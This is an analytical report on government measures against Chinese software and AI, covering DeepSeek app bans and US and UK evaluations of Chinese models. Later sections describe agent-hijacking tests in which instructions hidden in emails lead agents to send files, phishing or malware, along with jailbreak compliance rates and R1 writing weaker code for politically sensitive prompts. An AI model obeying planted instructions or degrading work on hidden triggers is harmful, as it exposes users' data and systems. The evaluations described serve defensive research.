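China's security argument is the one Washington used against Kaspersky. If it is sound for a Russian virus scanner in the United States, it is hard to dismiss for an American one in China. But American customers could replace Kaspersky with a product from any other acceptable country, while the Chinese instruction reserved the replacement business for Chinese firms. The Commerce Department also let Kaspersky respond to a provisional decision and then published its reasons. China issued its instruction privately, so the suppliers had no official reasoning to answer.

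### The vulnerability database and the 48-hour rule

Chinese authorities publish far more detail when they warn about ordinary software flaws. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecoms and promotes China's technology industries, does much of this work. It runs the NVDB, a platform that collects vulnerability reports and publishes warnings, including the July 2026 alert on Claude Code. Rules in force since September 2021 require companies that provide network products in China to report a vulnerability to the ministry within 48 hours of learning about it.

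Early reports can help a government warn hospitals or power companies. But a repair often takes weeks, and the same product may be running in many countries, so people abroad worry that the Chinese state may know how to break into systems before their owners can fix them. Microsoft warned in 2022 that parts of the Chinese government might stockpile the reported flaws as weapons, and it linked the rule to Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The evidence for that link is circumstantial, since skilled hackers also find such flaws themselves. Even if the NVDB acts in good faith, another agency could ask for its unpublished reports.

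### The warnings about OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate a user's computer, became hugely popular in early 2026 in China, where users call it "Lobster". Chinese authorities issued at least three notices about it within about five weeks, and all three concerned how people set it up.

The NVDB published the first warning by early February. It said attackers could take over a badly configured agent or trick it with planted instructions, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. It advised users to check whether their agent was reachable from the public internet, what it had permission to do and how it stored passwords and other credentials. On 10 March the national computer emergency team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", according to *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026). *Chinese Regulator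 Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that an attacker who got in could easily take full control of the system. The next day the NVDB followed with "six dos and six don'ts", which include installing official updates, strictly limiting exposure to the internet and giving the agent only the permissions it needs, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026).

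A user could act on this advice, and a researcher could test it by installing OpenClaw with its default settings. The American government's National Vulnerability Database, which is separate from the NVDB, also provides independent evidence of such weaknesses. Its entry *CVE-2026-28485* reports that versions of OpenClaw from 2026.1.5 up to, but not including, 2026.2.12 did not check who was sending commands to the agent's browser, so an attacker on the same local network could control it.

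The notices were also inconvenient for Chinese companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were renting out servers for running OpenClaw, and MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) reported that local governments were among those adopting it. Technical agencies in Beijing were trying to slow the adoption of software from which large domestic firms were earning money, which makes their warnings more credible than one aimed at a foreign competitor. According to ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users*, Beijing later banned the agent from government agencies and state-owned companies.

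## Restrictions on the DeepSeek app

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a free chatbot app worldwide in January 2025. By the end of the month it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and privacy regulators and security agencies in several countries soon restricted it. Researchers found serious security flaws in the app and on the company's servers, but published no evidence that the Chinese state had exploited them. Most of the restrictions cover only the hosted service, not the open-weight models that DeepSeek also publishes and that other companies run outside China.

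### What researchers found

On 29 January 2025 Wiz, an American cloud security company, reported that one of DeepSeek's databases was open to the internet. Wiz's researchers had checked which of DeepSeek's public web addresses accepted unusual connections, and two led to a database that required no password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text, and a visitor could have taken control of it. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz could not tell whether anyone else had found it first.

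A week later NowSecure, a company that sells security tests for mobile apps, published an analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app. It examined the app's code and recorded the traffic the app sent. It reported four main problems:

- The developers had switched off an Apple safeguard that blocks unencrypted connections. The app sent some registration and device data in the clear, so anyone on the same network could read or alter them.
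- Other data had only weak encryption. The app used 3DES, a method the US standards agency no longer approves for encrypting data, and its key was written into the app. Anyone who downloaded the app could extract the key.
- The app stored usernames, passwords and encryption keys insecurely on the phone.
- It sent data to servers of Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

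The first three problems look like careless engineering. DeepSeek already receives users' prompts, so it does not need a flaw to read them. A Chinese spy agency would gain little from a weakness that exposes the same data to every other country's spies. The fourth problem is a data flow rather than a flaw, and it could be an ordinary hosting arrangement, much as many American apps run on Amazon's cloud.

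Western AI companies have made similar mistakes. In 2023 Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal files, including passwords and employees' messages. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mac app stored conversations unencrypted until a developer pointed this out in July 2024. Neither discovery led to bans like those on DeepSeek. These isolated incidents do not show that DeepSeek's security was typical. Establishing that would require running the same tests on all the leading chatbot apps, and NowSecure's report covered only DeepSeek's.

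### Italy, South Korea and Berlin

Within two days of first writing to DeepSeek, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek had replied that it had never entered the Italian market, that it had removed the app from Italian stores and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website.

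Most of the violations the Garante listed concerned missing information and formalities. DeepSeek had answered the regulator's questions incompletely, published its privacy policy only in English, failed to give a legal basis for each use of data and appointed no representative in the EU. The Garante also objected to the storage of data in China, but did not allege that anyone there had misused the data. It had not finished its investigation when it issued the order. The order misdates the privacy policy to December 2025, ten months after the order was issued.

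A decision issued after the order by AGCM, the Italian competition and consumer authority, describes DeepSeek's web chat as accessible from Italy and the app as voluntarily withdrawn. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* says the service returned only after DeepSeek took corrective measures and made commitments on data protection.

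South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) investigated the app in more detail. DeepSeek admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law, and it stopped new downloads in February 2025, according to CADE's *Privacy violations*. In April the PIPC reported that the app had sent users' data to four or five companies in China and the United States without proper consent, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). One of them, Volcano Engine, received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices and networks. NowSecure had independently found traffic to the same company.

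DeepSeek said it had sent the data to improve the user experience and that it had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April, The Express Tribune reported. The PIPC's finding does not show that ByteDance or the Chinese government read the prompts. Most companies that rent servers from a cloud provider pass some user data to it, but DeepSeek did so without telling users or asking for their consent.

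The PIPC told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek had already added an age check during the inspection. It had also begun letting users opt out of having their prompts used for training, an option its competitors already offered, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April 2025, about ten weeks after its suspension.

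On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's conditions for sending data to China, stop the transfers or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did not comply. Kamp could have fined the company but decided against it because she could not enforce a fine in China, The Edge Singapore reported. On 27 June she instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

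An app store that receives such a report must review it but does not have to remove the app. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warned that this approach could turn app stores into judges of complicated privacy disputes. Both companies refused to block DeepSeek, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. Kamp planned to file a formal complaint about their refusal and could then take the case to a dispute settlement body.

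The EU has not formally recognised China's data protection as adequate, so under the GDPR DeepSeek had to show that German users' data would have equivalent protection there. Any company would find this hard to show while Chinese authorities have broad powers to demand data and foreigners have no effective way to challenge them in court. Kamp therefore did not have to prove that China had taken anyone's data. Under this rule, a regulator can treat the risk that a company will be compelled to hand over data as a legal question and decide it without secret intelligence.

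European regulators have applied these rules to Western companies too. The Garante fined the American facial recognition company Clearview €20 million in 2022 and banned ChatGPT in 2023, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. ChatGPT returned to Italy after about a month, once OpenAI had made changes. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because of surveillance under Section 702. The EU agreed a replacement in 2023, which gives participating American companies a legal route for data transfers that DeepSeek lacks.

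Italy's AGCM instead examined whether chatbots warned users clearly enough that their answers could be false. It obtained binding commitments from DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and a Turkish firm, according to Reuters' *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on ‘hallucination’ risks* (2026). Two of the three firms were not Chinese, and one was from the EU, so nationality is a poor explanation for the case.

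### Bans by security agencies

Security agencies worried more about what the Chinese government might do with the data, and they published less evidence. On 31 January 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek, citing data transfers abroad and the danger of leaks. The premier confirmed the ban for government bodies a few days later.

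Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies on 4 February to remove all DeepSeek products and block their use. It cited the amount of data the company collected and the possibility of a foreign government giving the company orders that conflicted with Australian law. The order was a short legal direction that did not include the technical analysis behind it. It did not stop private citizens from using the app.

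The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, issued a formal warning in July 2025, and the government banned DeepSeek's products in the state administration. NÚKIB cited weak data protection, extensive data collection and Chinese laws on cooperation with the state. Czech law obliges operators of important systems to consider such a warning when they assess their risks, which gives it more force than an ordinary security advisory. NÚKIB exempted open models that users run locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers, so its measure fit the risk better than a ban on all DeepSeek products and models would have.

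None of the three governments said what DeepSeek would have to change for the restrictions to be lifted. This is understandable where the main objection is Chinese law, which DeepSeek cannot change. But the leaks and weak encryption could be fixed, and an agency that cites them should say whether fixing them would affect its restrictions.

### American restrictions

American states acted first. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek on government devices within weeks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025) banned DeepSeek's applications on state equipment and state wireless networks. The order was signed on 11 February and gave employees until the next day to delete the apps. It cited possible access by the Chinese government, as well as studies that had found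 unencrypted transmissions and a failure to block harmful prompts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*.

In an April 2025 report, the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a serious threat to national security. It said the service sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the US government had already restricted. The claim drew on work by Feroot, a Canadian security company, which had found disguised code on DeepSeek's login page that could send information to China Mobile. Outside experts confirmed for the Associated Press that the code was there, but neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile in tests in North America.

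The committee also said DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive subjects in 85% of cases. Outsiders can test this claim by asking the chatbot about those subjects. Censorship makes a chatbot less reliable about Taiwan or Tiananmen, but it does not show that an app spies or leaks data.

The first government-wide order came more than a year later, on 24 July 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). A law of December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The department did not publish its order until 20 October. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended about four weeks before publication.

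DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law grew out of the directive against Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI issues first FASCSA exclusion and removal order against Acronis AG*. The law created a council of agencies that reviews suppliers and recommends bans. DHS decides whether to impose them for civilian agencies, and the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence decide for their own systems. A supplier has limited recourse after an order, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

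In its order, DHS cited DeepSeek's servers in China, Chinese legal powers, extensive data collection and "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in the iPhone app. Its sources included DeepSeek's own privacy policy, NowSecure's analysis and a House select committee report. The council may have had further evidence, but NowSecure's results were almost 18 months old by July 2026. A company can release dozens of updates in that time, so those results do not show how secure the app was when DHS banned it. The points about Chinese law and storage in China are stronger because they do not depend on the app's version.

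The order is a procurement ban. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes. American AI companies gain little direct revenue from the removal of a free app, but they may benefit if private customers treat the order as a warning. OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek, urged the US government in March 2025 to restrict Chinese AI models.

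### Repairs and open-ended bans

South Korea's approach worked better for ordinary users than Berlin's. The PIPC identified particular data flows, DeepSeek changed them, and people could then use an improved app. The commission could also check whether the company kept its promises. This depended on DeepSeek's cooperation, which Berlin did not get. In Italy, the company at first denied that EU law applied to it but reportedly made corrections later. Losing downloads gave the company a reason to cooperate, but Berlin could not make Apple and Google remove the app.

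The Korean solution does not prevent Chinese authorities from compelling DeepSeek to hand over prompts on its own servers, even if the company stops sending them to Volcano Engine. For that reason, South Korea treated its officials differently from the public and restricted the app on government computers in February 2025, citing data collection and possible leaks. A diplomat drafting a negotiating position does not face the same danger as a teenager asking for homework help, so a government can reasonably block the app for the diplomat and allow it for the teenager.

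Governments lose little by banning DeepSeek from official devices indefinitely, since they can choose from many other chatbots. But if fixing the app's security flaws can't end a ban, the ban gives DeepSeek no reason to improve its security. A government that never reviews its evidence may also keep citing flaws that no longer exist.

### What an app ban leaves out

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Within days, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their cloud services. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that the company did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app. Microsoft could ban the app and still offer the model because prompts to its own copy of R1 go to Microsoft's servers, not DeepSeek's.

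Most people cannot run the full model at home. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A leading AI chip of the time, Nvidia's H100, had 80 gigabytes of memory:

671 GB / 80 GB per chip ≈ 8.4, so at least nine chips.

A private user therefore either uses a much smaller model or relies on another company to host R1. Choosing an American or European host avoids sending data directly to China, but the user still has to trust that host.

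Early restrictions mostly targeted the app. For example, a Senate bill to remove DeepSeek from federal agencies covered the DeepSeek application or a successor "application or service" from High-Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The DHS order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". A government can impose such a rule on its own computers, but it has to find out which models its suppliers use. Some American politicians have proposed wider limits on Chinese model weights, which would be much harder to enforce.

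DHS also wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware". Ordinary malware is unlikely in the weights DeepSeek publishes, because their file format stores numbers and does not run programs when loaded. Any code that comes with the weights needs a separate check. A more realistic worry is that the model learned bad behaviour in training and shows it only in some situations. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* reports that US government testers found weaknesses in locally run DeepSeek models.

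### CrowdStrike's experiment on code quality

CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested for this kind of behaviour and published its results in November 2025. It ran its own copy of R1 so that filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the answers. The researchers took 50 programming tasks and added different descriptions of the customer, such as its location or the group it served. Some descriptions mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. The researchers ran each of the resulting 6,050 prompts five times, producing 30,250 answers, and used another AI model to judge how secure the code was.

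Without sensitive words, 19% of R1's programs contained severe vulnerabilities. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike described the largest effects as an increase of up to 50%, which is easy to misread. The Tibet result means about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred:

27.2% − 19% = 8.2 percentage points, and 8.2 / 19 ≈ 43%.

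R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in about 45% of cases, while the Western models in the test almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 planned the program in detail before refusing. The researchers ran the model themselves, so the refusals must have come from its training.

The refusals are good evidence of political training, but the weaker code is harder to interpret. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules could have taught it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its work on unrelated tasks. Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on one kind of bad behaviour changes how a model behaves elsewhere, supports the general idea. CrowdStrike did not accuse DeepSeek of deliberately sabotaging programs for Tibetans or Uyghurs.

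There are also less political explanations. Unusual details in a prompt might distract the model, or the training data might contain worse code from some settings than from others. With 50 tasks and five runs, each description produced only 250 programs, so a rate of 27% has a margin of error of roughly five or six points. The researchers tried more than a hundred descriptions, and the worst results from such a large set will usually exaggerate the real effect. An automated judge can also make mistakes, though these would explain the difference only if it judged code from the sensitive prompts more harshly.

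CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it benefits when customers worry about AI-written code. In January 2026, Beijing reportedly told Chinese companies to replace CrowdStrike's products, among others. But anyone with enough computing power can download R1 and repeat the experiment, so the company's interests matter less than they would if the assessment were secret. Researchers repeating it could add equally unusual but politically harmless descriptions and have human experts check some of the code.

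For most users the 19% is a bigger problem than the extra eight points. Companies that use R1 need to test all the code it writes, and those tests would also catch many of the additional flaws, whatever caused them.

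## American government tests of Chinese models

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Since September 2025, CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models, one of them jointly with the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In these tests, Chinese models were several months behind the best American ones. Their security varied widely, from DeepSeek's easily manipulated models of 2025 to the much more resistant GLM-5.2 of June 2026. None of the evaluations reported a backdoor.

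### An evaluator inside the Commerce Department

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether rivals' systems bring security flaws or "malign foreign influence". CAISI is also the AI industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems, and NIST counts it among its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

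The Commerce Department promotes American technology and can restrict foreign technology, as it did when it banned sales of Kaspersky's software and put Huawei on the Entity List. CAISI is part of the department, so its testers work for officials who benefit when a Chinese model does badly. The testers also rely on American AI companies for access to versions of those companies' models with some safeguards switched off. These ties don't make the measurements wrong, and because most of the Chinese models are open-weight, outsiders can repeat the public tests and would probably find a false result.

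Chinese developers publish little safety data themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine by the time of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run private tests, but customers often have to rely on what outsiders find.

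### The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so the results apply to copies that companies run on their own machines.

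NIST reported five main results:

- **Capability:** The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber security it solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost:** One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.
- **Hijacking:** Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's planted instructions.
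- **Jailbreaks:** When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- **Political narratives:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The cost result surprised people who knew DeepSeek for its low prices. CAISI compared the cost of finishing a task. A model with cheap tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) can cost more by that measure if it uses many of them. The cheaper American model was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*.

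For a company whose staff use the model, the hijacking results matter more than the jailbreak results. A hijacker is an outsider who attacks the user, so the company would be the victim. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break its rules, and the likely victims are the people that user wants to scam or hack. Jailbreak resistance also matters less for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove the trained refusals.

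CAISI measured political narratives by asking the models politically sensitive questions and counting the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in the answers. Hartford, a developer of "uncensored" AI models, objected that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese views, and that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias (Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*). He is right that a slanted answer is not a security vulnerability, though it is still a defect in a product that people use to look things up. Without a similar test of American models, it is hard to say how unusual that defect is.

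### How a hijacking test works

Evaluators test whether an agent can be hijacked by giving it an ordinary task and hiding a malicious instruction in the material it has to read. For example, they might ask it to summarise the day's emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The tests take place in a simulated office with invented data. If the agent follows the hidden instruction, the evaluators count the hijacking as successful. Some of the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details in the simulation.

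The success rate depends heavily on which attacks the evaluators try. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test system from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% when CAISI tried each attack once to 80% when it tried each 25 times.

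These results are a reason for caution about the twelvefold difference. Developers can train a model to resist known attacks, so a test that uses them may favour the company that has studied them most, even though a determined attacker would look for new ones.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, so buying an American model does not remove the danger. But some models were hijacked far more often than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, but not the reverse. This suggests that models differ in general resistance, and that a ranking does not depend entirely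 on the choice of attacks.

### Lutnick's claim and the scores

Announcing the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful in the evaluation itself. It wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and that its measurements had known limitations, as quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*.

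The scores only partly support Lutnick. In December 2025 CAISI published a table covering eight of the capability benchmarks. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, but by very different margins. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 73.5 and V3.1 scored 40.0. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, they scored 89.8 and 89.0. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight, two of them in mathematics, and beat gpt-oss on six.

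The comparison with gpt-oss is the most relevant for a company that wants to run a model on its own machines, because gpt-oss was the only American model in the test that anyone could download. Such a company would have found DeepSeek's model better than gpt-oss for most purposes but worse for cyber security. "Trailing far behind" fairly described DeepSeek's position against the best closed American models in hacking tasks, but was an exaggeration elsewhere.

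Lutnick's second claim went beyond what CAISI had measured. The hijacking results show a danger in using particular DeepSeek models as agents, but they do not show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. The benchmarks also did not test whether China could compel DeepSeek to do anything or cut users off.

Axios reported that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the test results would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and that Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies called Chinese models "Huawei on steroids". The comparison fits the models' low price and fast spread, but it fits the technology less well because DeepSeek cannot update or switch off a model that someone else has downloaded.

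### From Kimi K2 Thinking to GLM-5.2

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models. It did outscore GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark, by 93.1 to 91.8. In the political test, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

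The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. To get a single figure for each model, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In CAISI's version, the students are models. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then

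P(the model solves the task) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI converted the abilities to a points scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high:

10^((1,260 − 800) / 400) ≈ 14.

If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time. The lag in months is based on when an American model first reached a similar score, and it averages very different skills. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind it in abstract reasoning and hacking, so a tutoring company and a security company would notice different gaps.

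V4 Pro did better on cost. CAISI found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind the American models overall and four months behind in cyber security. The overall gap may have narrowed less than the change from eight months to six suggests, because CAISI had dropped the abstract reasoning test on which V4 Pro had done badly.

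GLM-5.2 also did well against hijacking. The testers tried four attacker goals, with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents, and used the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. They then used an automated system that kept inventing attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one attacker goal and one hiding place, so it is a narrower basis for the ranking.

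In CAISI's misuse tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused to work as an agent developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, when the testers stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber capabilities, hijacking or safeguards.

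The twelvefold figure comes from tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528 and doesn't describe Chinese models in general. GLM-5.2, which a Chinese developer released about a year later, was much more resistant.

### Changes in tone and method

The September 2025 announcement quoted a minister near the top and presented almost every finding as a failure of DeepSeek. The 2026 reports are drier. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the strongest open-weight model at its release and that its security was "mixed", and it set the developer's claims beside its own measurements. It also published findings inconvenient for American companies, such as V4 Pro's lower costs, which gives readers more reason to trust its criticisms of Chinese models.

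CAISI also became more transparent about its testing. It explained its scoring formula, listed its settings and said which safeguards were active in each test. It no longer measured political narratives in its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which made them narrower but removed the part that critics could most easily call propaganda.

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI still published its findings on GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model in July. If the instruction in practice stops only reports on American models, the public will get detailed accounts of the weaknesses of Chinese models and see American models mainly as the standard of comparison. This could give readers a lopsided picture even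 if every published figure is correct.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Within days, the press reported that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

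The institutes used two tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the first, ExploitBench, which contains 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The tester gives a model each vulnerability and scores how powerful an attack the model can build. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert around 20 hours.

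The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores:

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two best American models had completed it in six and seven. With only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% could plausibly succeed once. The models rank in the same order by average number of steps, which is a steadier measure.

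Even a single success matters to defenders. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders, did not penalise the attacker for setting off alarms and contained a route that the designers had deliberately left open.

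The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI's involvement makes bias towards American companies less likely, because Britain has less to gain from their success. But a joint test does not provide the confirmation that two separate evaluations would.

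### The choice of American models

Hartford was wrong to complain that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because the test included gpt-oss. His complaint is stronger for particular results. The twelvefold hijacking figure compares DeepSeek with American "frontier" models, but a company choosing between two downloadable models needs to know how gpt-oss would have done. Hartford says gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak, but he gives no measurements.

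Kimi K3's apparent lag also depends on which American models it is compared with. UK AISI and CAISI compared it with "the most cyber-capable" American models, which they did not name in the text. Six days earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, which is 44 points below the unnamed models but only 6 to 9 points below GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both of which were publicly available. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between them.

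Both comparisons are useful. A government that wants to know how far Chinese laboratories are behind American ones should look at the strongest models, while a hospital worried about criminals should care more about what Kimi K3 can do than what a better model could do.

### Filters on one side, bare weights on the other

AI companies protect hosted models by training them to refuse some requests and by adding separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI switched these filters off when it measured the American models' abilities and left them on when it measured their security. The Chinese models had no added filters in either case.

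CAISI said it removed the filters from the American models for the capability tests because filters would have hidden what the models could do. For the security tests, it wanted to reproduce what an ordinary user would get, and a company that downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filter with it. Each decision is reasonable, but together they mean that the capability results show the American models at their most capable and the security results show them at their safest, a combination no ordinary customer can buy.

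The comparison is also weak evidence of which developer trained its model better, because a filter can make up for weak training. A company hosting a Chinese model can add its own filter, as Hartford recommends for any model. CAISI tested the model as downloaded, so its results are appropriate for users who add no filter but too pessimistic for those who do. CAISI acknowledged that tests of Z.ai's hosted service might give different results.

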